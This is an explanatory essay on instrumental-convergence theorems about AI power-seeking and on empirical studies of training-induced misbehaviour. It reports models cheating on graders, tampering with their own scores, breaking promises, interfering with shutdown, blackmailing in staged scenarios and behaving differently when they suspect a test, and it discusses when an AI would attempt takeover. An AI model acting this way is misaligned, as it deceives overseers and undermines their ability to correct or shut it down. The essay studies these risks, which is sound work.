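In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a result that needs fewer assumptions about the environment. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), explains the result in detail before criticising it. The result concerns an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward for each state it visits. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, with later rewards counting for less.

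Suppose that shutdown leaves an agent in one state forever, while staying on lets it choose among 99 other states and settle in the one it likes best. We don't know the agent's rewards, so imagine assigning any 100 different rewards to the states at random. The highest is equally likely to land on each state, so staying on is best for 99 of every 100 possible goals.

Turner and colleagues generalise this count. If two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the first part contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the second, then at least as many goals favour the first action as favour the second. They count goals by shuffling the same rewards among the states in every possible way. They also define the power of a state *s* as

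POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for the agent's present state, and *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward it could collect from now on, including the present one. E is the average over the goals the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the present state, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step. In the example with 100 states, if the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5, and the position from which the agent can pick the best of 99 states has a power of 0.99.

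Turner and colleagues conjecture from these results that agents that look far ahead will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that this goes well beyond what they proved. An agent might be able to keep its options open without taking anything from humans, and it might have more options with humans around.

His sharpest criticism is of the counting itself. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but can never leave. In every Dreamland state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has 200 states. The agent now has 299 states to choose from, and for about two-thirds of goals (200 out of 299), the best one is in Dreamland. By the same reasoning that made shutdown unattractive, most agents would now enter Dreamland and remain harmless.

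Thorstad argues that either response creates a problem for Turner and colleagues. If they accept the result, the danger has an easy fix, which is to offer machines a Dreamland. If they say that a sophisticated agent would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another, they abandon the principle that options with more states are more appealing. In that case, we can infer little about how many agents would avoid shutdown from the fact that someone represented it as a single state.

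This is a strong objection to using the count as a prediction, but it does not show that real machines would accept shutdown or Dreamland. However many states Dreamland contained, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to enter it because there are no paperclips there. In such cases the agent's choice depends on whether it can still get what it wants, and Tarsney's approach comes closer to capturing this.

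### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney works with decision trees, in which an agent makes a series of choices, with chance events along the way, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. He calls a list of probabilities for those outcomes a lottery. Choosing a strategy amounts to choosing a lottery, and an agent has more power when it has a larger set of lotteries to choose from. For example, an agent might be able to make outcome A anywhere from 10% to 60% likely. With more money or better tools, it might be able to make A anywhere from 5% to 90% likely.

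Tarsney represents ignorance about what the agent wants by supposing that a random process generates its utility function. He assumes only that the process doesn't favour any outcome in advance, doesn't rule out any range of utility functions, and practically never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. He calls an expected-utility maximiser with such a utility function a random agent, and defines three strengths of instrumental convergence. A goal is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option that serves the goal as to choose the alternative. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose that option than the alternative, and absolutely convergent if the agent is practically certain to choose it.

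How strong the convergence is depends on what "a larger set" means. Tarsney examines four meanings.

| Why position A gives more power than position B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and at least one more | It is more likely to choose A (strict) |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, with room to adjust each one in any direction | It is practically certain to choose A (absolute) |
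| A offers every lottery that B offers and more, once we relabel the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose A (weak) |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, with room to adjust each one in any direction, once we relabel the outcomes | It is more likely to choose A (strict) |

Relabelling lets us compare power over different things. Someone who can choose between tea and coffee has as much power, in this sense, as someone who can choose between a red and a blue shirt. But with relabelling, a position may not be more attractive just because it offers more options. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent can accept a fixed lottery that favours outcome 1, or choose between two lotteries that both favour outcome 2. The agent takes the choice only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, and a random agent is equally likely to have either preference.

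Survival fits the first two rows of the table quite well. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so its only remaining lottery is over what happens in the world without it. An agent that survives can usually get about the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can also get others. This argument does not depend on how many states someone draws, so the Dreamland objection does not apply to it. An agent locked in Dreamland still loses access to lotteries it could have had outside.

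Similarly, an agent that receives information without giving anything up for it can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway, so the information can't reduce its options. I. J. Good, who also proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, proved a closely related theorem. The case is somewhat weaker for resources such as money, energy and computing power. Tarsney notes that supposing they help with every goal is an idealisation.

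If one position gives more power in the sense of the table's second row, a random agent would also accept some risk, though perhaps a tiny one, to reach it. The result therefore describes more than how agents break ties. Its main limitation is that real choices rarely fit these definitions exactly, because nearly every option closes off something that another would have left open. A machine that fights humans for control, for example, gives up whatever it could have achieved by staying on good terms with them.

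### When power does not predict choices

Tarsney proves that we can't deal with such trade-offs by giving every situation a power score and predicting that agents will usually choose the higher one. No complete ranking of situations works for all random agents, because agents with different goals want different kinds of power.

Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and must choose between two powers. It can remove one outcome of its choice, which leaves the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each. Or it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, which leaves the other nine with 1/12 each.

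An easily pleased agent gives nine of the outcomes a utility of 1 and the remaining one a utility of 0. It prefers to remove the bad outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1. Raising the probability of a good one would give it 11/12, because the bad outcome would still have a probability of 1/12. A hard-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other nine a utility of 0. It prefers to raise the probability of the good outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1/4, while removing a bad one would give it 1/9.

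We can't predict both agents' choices by ranking one power above the other. Tarsney's three conditions allow a random process to produce mostly agents of the first kind or mostly agents of the second. To say which power an agent will probably choose, we need to know something about its goals or where they came from.

This limit largely doesn't apply to absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can get the one it likes best, so no expected-utility maximiser could do better in any other position. Nobody is likely to have exactly this power, but Tarsney shows that agents would find near-absolute power nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries changes expected utility only slightly.

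Every agent would like absolute power, but not every agent would take risks to get it. Suppose both agents in the example could gamble on absolute power, and failure would lead to an outcome they value at 0. The easily pleased agent can already get an expected utility of 1 by removing the bad outcome, so it would refuse to gamble. The hard-to-please agent can expect only 1/4 without gambling, so it would take any gamble with more than a 25% chance of success. A machine is most dangerous in this respect if it considers nearly every future that humans would choose almost worthless. A machine that wanted to turn all available matter into paperclips might see those futures this way.

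Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have rivals and pursuing power is risky. So whether a machine has a motive to take control depends partly on whether it could succeed. Evidence that a takeover would be difficult therefore also suggests that a machine is less likely to attempt one.

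More power for one agent does not always mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, but would give way if anyone suggested something else, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and will not defer to each other. He leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power would also try to take it from others.

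### Random desires about whole worlds

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion by a similar method. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. Each complete way the world could turn out gets a random score. The scores are independent of each other and have the same expected value.

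If Sia makes a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the actions are. This result is weak evidence about convergence, since power is useful mainly for later choices and Sia has none to make here. Gallow finds some biases when Sia has three or more options or makes a series of choices.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an action with many possible results is an average of many random scores, so it tends to be middling. The expected utility of an action with one certain result is a single random score, which varies more, so that action is more often the best option and also more often the worst. The effect can be modest. In one example with three options, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

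Gallow also finds that Sia tends to keep its present desires in many simple cases, as Bostrom expected, and that it favours choices that lead to further choices. In one of his examples, Sia sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes, the first is Sia's favourite only one time in ten, so it will usually wait.

He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. A preference for more choices may even work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it is still alive. With at most ten rounds, there are eleven possible plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. If Sia picks a plan at the start and is equally likely to pick any of them, it will probably play. Seeking resources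 can also waste time. An agent whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible should go straight to the shop, because acquiring advanced technology first would delay it.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree about survival mainly because they describe outcomes differently. In Tarsney's argument, an agent that survives and does nothing can face the same chances of each outcome as one that dies. Gallow's agent, Sia, can care about everything in the world, including which action it took. Dying and surviving while doing nothing are then different outcomes, and random desires may favour either.

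Tarsney's description fits an agent with a narrow goal better. A machine that cared only about the number of paperclips would be indifferent to nearly everything else, including how the paperclips were made. Random desires about whole worlds, by contrast, would be a chaotic mixture of likes and dislikes that no engineer would want to produce. But Gallow's picture includes agents that care how they get their results, which is important because an agent that objects to deception or killing may turn down a good deal of power.

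Gallow adds that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be improbable. People asked for a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but any given person will probably choose neither. Similarly, even if random desires made Sia more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, extermination might still be very improbable.

### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

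Gallow's finding that agents tend to keep their desires supports one item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is having good reasons for one's ends. Arguments for instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality, and they argue that an agent never violates means-rationality by abandoning a goal. While the agent has the goal, it has not yet failed to achieve it, and by the time it fails, it no longer has the goal.

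In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is rejecting a necessary means to it. Southan, answering a similar objection about someone who gives up the goal of eating cake, says an agent can take into account that it will no longer have a goal and regard the later failure of that goal as irrelevant.

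Other participants trace the disagreement to how an agent scores the future. If *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ) is the value of the state at time *t* according to the goal that the agent has at that time, an agent might maximise either

*V*₀(*s*₀) + *V*₀(*s*₁) + *V*₀(*s*₂) + …

or

*V*₀(*s*₀) + *V*₁(*s*₁) + *V*₂(*s*₂) + ….

An agent that maximises the upper sum judges every future moment by its present goal, so it has a reason to protect that goal. An agent that maximises the lower sum judges each moment by whatever goal it will have then, so it has no reason to protect its present goal and would do best to give itself one that is very easy to achieve.

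The critics are right about the theorems' agents, which judge the future by their present utility function. Southan also accepts that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and says the paper does not predict what an agent will do. The paper is better evidence that other kinds of agent are conceivable than that the usual argument fails. If engineers could build a capable machine that did not judge the future by its present goal, it would lack one of the standard reasons to resist correction.

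### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

Even if power is useful for nearly every goal, an agent may not pursue it. In his definition, Bostrom moves in a single sentence from the claim that something is useful for many goals to the claim that many agents are likely to pursue it. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather spend the time on other things and might well fail.

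Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
2. A wide range of agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

An argument that machines would take over needs the last of these, which is by far the strongest. Thorstad wants to be paid because money helps him do many things he wants to do, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people would want to rule the world, and he thinks this is not only because they expect to fail.

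For the same reason, a slightly misaligned machine need not be dangerous. Thorstad's example is a system that places a little too much value on people drinking green tea. This flaw would not lead it to overthrow anybody. To do that, it would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or value something else so highly that this harm hardly counted. The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares has a similar threshold. The agent is sure to exploit a region it cares about only if what it gains elsewhere outweighs the most it could lose in that region.

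One reply is that a superintelligence could gain power so easily that it would have little reason to hold back. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks would be small is assuming something about the agent's desires. This is right about moral scruples, since a machine that objected to harming people would not object less as it became more capable. But greater intelligence would reduce other obstacles, such as effort and the risk of failure, for almost any agent. Human safety would then depend much more on the machine's values than it does on the values of people who have no chance of ruling the world.

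A theorem could also be worrying without showing that power-seeking is certain. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough cause for worry. He thinks it would be more useful to calculate how often agents would seek power when they had only a small chance of success and failure would be very bad for them. That would require a well-founded estimate of which goals they are likely to have.

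### What the theorems assume

Turner, Tarsney and Gallow all treat the agent's goal as the result of a random process. This is a reasonable way to represent complete ignorance, but people who build a machine know something about what it will want. Thorstad illustrates the difference with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the numbers, we get a man who would rather rob her, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have been that man. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of ways to reassign the values so that a crime ranks highest, but it does not make him more likely to commit one.

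Thorstad expects a superintelligence with even imperfect moral learning to be similarly far from most of the goals a shuffle could produce. This depends on how well training works, because a machine can learn what people value without coming to value it. Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. They might be benign or include a dislike of power. If we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it, and power-seeking may still be more likely overall. That symmetry no longer holds if developers deliberately train the agent to avoid power.

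The theorems also assume that the agent maximises expected utility or total reward. Tarsney is sceptical of the argument, which Omohundro also uses, that we should expect real machines to do this because agents that don't can suffer avoidable losses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that no realistic machine could maximise expected utility in a complicated environment, since it would have to know nearly everything. They still expect a powerful system that approximates a maximiser to take the same resources a maximiser would, if it can work out how.

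One alternative is an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, an idea that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon in 1956. Such an agent might have no reason to take over the world to fetch some milk. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that it might also accept a plan to build a powerful maximiser to do the job. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic difficulty that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Expected-utility theory supplies one, but an agent that works differently might need another.

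Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that developers can avoid the danger either by not building powerful agents that behave like maximisers or by giving such agents goals that include enough of what humans care about. Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for particular behaviour rather than drawing their goals at random, so whether real machines resemble the agents in the theorems depends on what that training produces.

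## What goals does training give AI systems, and do they seek power now?

The theorems about power assume that an agent's goal is drawn at random, but developers shape real AI systems deliberately, first by training them on human writing and then by rewarding some kinds of behaviour. The results are not always what developers intended. In experiments, current models have cheated, broken promises and interfered with attempts to shut them down. It is much less clear that any of them seeks power, because most of this behaviour also has more ordinary explanations and because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested.

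### How training produces something like a goal

A language model begins as a predictor of text. Developers feed it an enormous amount of human writing, cut into words and parts of words called tokens, and adjust it to give a higher probability to whichever token comes next. Its error on each token is

−ln *p*(next token | text so far),

which is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of 50%, and about 3 if it gave it 5%. Nothing in this formula depends on what happens in the world after the prediction, so a model at this stage has no obvious goal of its own. It can continue a saint's diary as easily as a swindler's letter. But it does learn what people want and how they go about getting it, honestly or otherwise.

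Developers then train the model to play one character consistently, usually a helpful assistant. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published what it calls a constitution, a set of principles for this training. According to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, Anthropic uses the principles to generate training data. Because the principles are only an input to training, the finished model may not always follow them.

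In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as repairing a computer program, and a grader (usually another program) scores the attempt. Training then makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) lists three ingredients: the starting model, the reward rule, and the tasks. The starting model matters because training can strengthen only behaviour that sometimes occurs, so a model that never produces a right answer gets no reward to learn from.

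A little algebra shows how much the starting point can matter. Suppose the model responds to a task in way *i* with probability π*ᵢ* and earns a reward *rᵢ* for it. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each round of training raises the model's leaning towards that response in proportion to

π*ᵢ* × (*rᵢ* − average reward).

Suppose a model solves a task honestly 30% of the time, cheats 3% of the time and otherwise fails. If the grader cannot detect cheating and gives one point for either an honest solution or a cheat, the average reward is 0.33. The push towards honest work is then 0.3 × (1 − 0.33), or about 0.20, while the push towards cheating is only 0.02. Both become more common, but honest work increases more. A post by the research group Geodesic, *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, discusses this pattern under the name "rich-get-richer". On tasks that are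 too hard to solve honestly, however, only cheating earns any reward, so training strengthens only cheating.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning changes models only slightly. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked models' internal features and found small, gradual changes, mostly in features related to formatting. Adjusting those features directly reproduced about 80% of the improvement from reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training mainly draws out what a model could already do. Other researchers disagree, and some find that very long training extends a model's reasoning. Even a small change could matter for a model's goals, since a model that can already deceive people needs only a stronger tendency to do it.

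Training a model in this way may give it habits that earned rewards without making reward its goal, much as a person praised for good manners as a child may stay polite without thinking about praise. Which habits or goals a model ends up with is an empirical question, and developers have often guessed wrong.

### How training goes wrong

Sometimes the problem is the reward itself. Nobody can write down exactly what people value, so developers reward something easier to measure, and the system finds a way to score well without doing what they wanted. Thorstad mentions an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes and was rewarded for seeing few dry ones. It learned to put a bucket over its head. Russell imagines the same problem in a superintelligence that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up medical trials.

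A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which AI researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent could earn the reward just by running to the right. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still ran to the right. Another agent learned to open chests with keys. When researchers gave it plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Both agents needed more varied training, rather than a better reward, so that pursuing the wrong goal would no longer earn the same reward as pursuing the right one.

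It is hard to predict which goal a system will pursue in new situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the features that stood out most drove the agents' behaviour. An agent that its designer meant to pursue a coin may therefore respond to something more conspicuous instead.

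Language models learn bad shortcuts as well. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports four controlled experiments in which models trained with flawed rewards learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests, overstate their confidence, copy text that automatic scoring favoured, or tamper with their own scores. Ordinary performance sometimes stayed level or even improved as the shortcut spread, so a developer who watched only the usual measures would have missed the problem. Some of the shortcuts also persisted or spread during further training.

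### Do language models understand too much to make crude mistakes?

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language models make catastrophe less likely. An agent built on one can be given goals in ordinary English, and the model can interpret them as people normally would, so nobody has to reduce human values to a formula. Thorstad agrees, and tested Russell's cancer example on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. When told to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, GPT-4o proposed sensible research. When asked about giving everyone tumours, it refused and explained why this would be wrong.

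Thorstad accepts that some wrong goals will survive training and go unnoticed. But he argues that as systems become more capable and learn from a wider range of situations, their mistakes become less extreme, as people's do. No known example involves anything close to a machine that would disempower humanity to achieve its goal, and many involve very simple programs.

This is a good argument against the idea that a machine would take instructions absurdly literally. Russell's medical superintelligence would have to understand all of biology while knowing almost nothing about its patients. But GPT-4o's reply shows only what it knew and was inclined to say in a conversation. Dung's distinction between knowing what is right and being moved by it applies here, because a model that cheats on a programming task usually knows that its user wanted a program that works.

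Understanding may even help bad behaviour spread from one task to others. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reviews several studies of this. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to imitate insecure computer code, and the models began to give malicious advice and to assert that humans should be enslaved, though the training examples concerned neither. One explanation is that training on harmful code made the models more likely to play a harmful character. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect when a model learned to cheat in the company's real programming exercises. The model went on to cooperate with people who had bad intentions and to sabotage work. They could prevent this, for example by adding varied safety training. When researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated the work with openly available models,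 the models reliably learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was less consistent.

The standard worry that machines will take instructions too literally looks dated. The worry now is that a model could understand its instructions and the people behind them very well, but still have learned from millions of graded exercises to do something else that scores higher.

### Does competition favour selfish machines?

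AI systems undergo selection through competition between companies as well as through training. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that this competition will favour selfish systems. He uses "selfish" as evolutionary biologists do, for traits that spread at the expense of others, whatever the system feels or intends. Suppose one company requires a human to approve each decision and its rival lets the machine decide. If the rival is faster and cheaper, the first company must do the same or lose its customers, even if both would have preferred to keep humans in charge. Systems that make themselves hard to replace will also tend to last longer.

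Hendrycks doubts that the forces that made animals cooperate would restrain machines. Animals help their relatives, but an AI system's closest relatives would be other AI systems. Animals also return favours, but humans might soon have little to offer a machine that it could not get faster from another machine.

Boudry and Friederich's answer, that breeders made dogs friendly by controlling which ones reproduced, rests on the point that selection favours whatever gets copied, selfish or not. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) puts this into mathematics, using a model that Brennan and Lo devised in 2011. In each generation, many copies of an agent face the same situation and must either get on with their task or do something else. The humans who use the agent reward the task action with probability *p*, and the alternative the rest of the time. Let *f* be the fraction of copies that choose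 the task action. In the simplest case, rewarded copies all leave the same number of successors and the others leave none, so the long-run growth rate of the population is a constant plus

*p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

The population grows fastest when *f*, the share of copies that get on with the task, equals *p*, the share of the time users want that. If users want it 80% of the time, a population in which every copy always gets on with the task will die out the first time users want something else. In the fastest-growing population, 80% of copies get on with the task and 20% do the alternative. In this case, selection produces agents that behave in proportion to what people reward, and it doesn't give them a wish to dominate.

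However, the model assumes that what people reward stays fixed and that the agents cannot influence it. A system that could flatter its users, or persuade them that they needed it, would do well by changing *p* instead of adapting to it. Hendrycks's forecast is therefore most plausible where machines influence the people who choose between them, or where competition leaves those people little choice. The critics are right that selection alone does not imply either condition.

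Selection might also happen among copies of a single system while people are using it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers models that care about scoring well or remaining in use. It suggests that one copy might acquire a more ambitious goal and pass it on through shared memory or continued training, so the goal might need to arise only once. This is a conjecture about future systems, but researchers can now measure the tendency it starts from, which is caring about one's score.

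### Do models side with whoever marks their work?

A model that tries to do what its developers want and a model that tries to please its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research gave models false beliefs in which the grader and the developers wanted different things (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals. In one set, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leaders preferred double ones. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and compared the code the copies wrote.

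The documents must contrast different parties' preferences because, when earlier documents described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that everyone else shared it. A model that switched to single quotation marks might then have been trying to please its users. Trivial matters of style also help, because they have no right answer that could explain the model's choice.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four saved versions of OpenAI's model o3, from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 kinds of programming test, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. When the documents set two of these three against each other, the results changed much less between versions, so the models had not simply become more responsive to documents about authority.

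The next experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Some copies of the model received documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty, and other copies received documents with these preferences reversed. The table gives the share of cases in which the model broke its promise.

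| Version of o3 | Believed that the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, and believing that the grader wanted completion did not make it worse. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its promise more often. This is encouraging because the model could keep a promise when it thought promises counted, but it also means that good behaviour in a test may reveal only what the model thinks the examiner wants. In one case that the researchers picked out, the late version described its own plan as "explicit deception" before carrying it out.

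Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training other models to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, though it had trouble with the model trained to please users. They also applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. In a similar comparison with Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

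The results also vary. The increase over o3's training was clear in two of the four main programming tests and mixed in the other two. A researcher writing as vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, December 4, 2026). It therefore seems that reinforcement learning can teach a model to please the grader, but that whether it does depends on the model and the training.

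### Why would such a trait spread?

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

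Suppose a model goes through 10,000 rounds of training spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 10 chances to earn a reward, while the general strategy of working out what the grader will reward, and doing that, gets 10,000. If the training covered only two kinds of task, each special trick would get 5,000 chances, and the general strategy's advantage would be much smaller. *Physics of RL*, an earlier study of a toy model, found that even when reward-seeking was very rare at the start, enough variety in training could make it dominant.

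The standard fix for an agent that runs to the right instead of looking for the coin is to vary its training, which exposes goals that only happened to fit the original environment. Varied training doesn't expose a model that aims at the reward itself, because that goal fits every training environment. Developers who vary training to remove narrow mistakes may therefore encourage models to aim at reward.

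Siding with a grader is very different from seeking power, and a model trying to get a good mark on a programming exercise has no evident goal concerning who governs the world. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. Their test cannot distinguish them, because both would do what they think the grader wants. A model that seeks approval for its own sake might eventually try to take control of whatever issues the rewards, if it could plan that far ahead. A model protecting another goal could stop cooperating once graders no longer had power over it.

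### Do models resist being switched off?

Experiments on shutdown come closer to the behaviour that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and arranged for the computer to begin shutting down before they had finished. One of the models, o3, interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Newspapers reported this as a machine trying to save itself.

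Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected instead that the models were confused by conflicting instructions. One instruction was to finish the problems and another was to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, and neither was given priority. The shutdown appeared as an obstacle to the task in Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning, and they found no sign that the model cared about its own survival. When they specified that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, both Gemini and o3 stopped interfering. A later Palisade paper reported that some models still interfered at times despite explicit instructions not to, so ambiguity explains much of the behaviour but perhaps not all of it.

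The original result is still relevant to instrumental convergence, because a model that treats a shutdown as an obstacle to its maths problems resembles Omohundro's chess-playing robot. But a sentence of clarification usually stopped this behaviour in the models, and it would not stop the robot, whose goal is fixed. The models were following an instruction and dropped it when a clearer one took precedence, as a tool with unclear instructions would. Present evidence gives little reason to think that such models hold any goal firmly enough to fight for it.

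### The comparison with talking apes

The most thorough criticism of this research came from researchers at AISI, a government body that tests AI. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examined studies of "scheming", which means pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically, and compared them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Many scientists thought they would soon be able to talk with apes. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and analysed every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking repeatedly for an orange.

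Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming has repeated several of these errors. It relies too much on striking anecdotes. People often cite the story that GPT-4 deceived a human worker into helping it, but usually leave out that a researcher had suggested hiring the worker and did the web browsing for the model. Studies also lack proper comparisons. In a well-known paper on "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly, the researchers had told or trained the models to do this, so the results may simply show that models follow instructions.

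Their objection about cover stories applies to the shutdown tests. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if the model wavered between the two, but the same wavering sounds like a fight for survival when the conflicting instructions concern a shutdown. Similarly, when a model in an invented office drama blackmails an employee, it may do so because the researchers removed every other way of reaching its goal and put it under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly, which tells us little about how the actor behaves offstage.

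The AISI team does not claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely, in future systems, and it thinks some results survive its criticism. In a study of models playing chess against a much stronger program, o3 tried to tamper with the game itself in 74% of cases, and the team accepts that this was cheating. The researchers who ran the study also counted an unexpected move as possible cheating, though it might simply have been a bad move.

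Højmark and colleagues meet many of these objections. They state in advance what different kinds of model should do, compare copies of a model that hold opposite beliefs, use the invented law as a control, and count results over thousands of attempts. Their documents are still artificial, and their conclusions cover mainly programming tasks. Playing a part is also less reassuring in a model than in an actor, who stops when the play ends. A company may give a model real tools and leave it playing the same part for days at a time. If the part includes cheating or lying, the effects are real whether or not the model truly wants anything.

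### When a model suspects that it is in a test

Models can sometimes recognise a test. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which researchers showed models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test. The models did better than chance. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that suspected a test and acted on that suspicion. In a task where a grader and users preferred different things, one model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the same kind of conflict as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

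A model that suspects it is being tested is not necessarily faking good behaviour. It might behave well for the right reasons and still notice that a scenario looks contrived, as an honest shop assistant might notice a mystery shopper. Summerfield and colleagues also warn that a model's ability to recognise a test when asked about one does not show that it applies this ability to its own situation. Even so, a test that a model recognises cannot easily show how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. Low rates of bad behaviour are less reassuring than they look, both for this reason and because a late version of o3 was found to keep or break promises according to what it thought the grader wanted.

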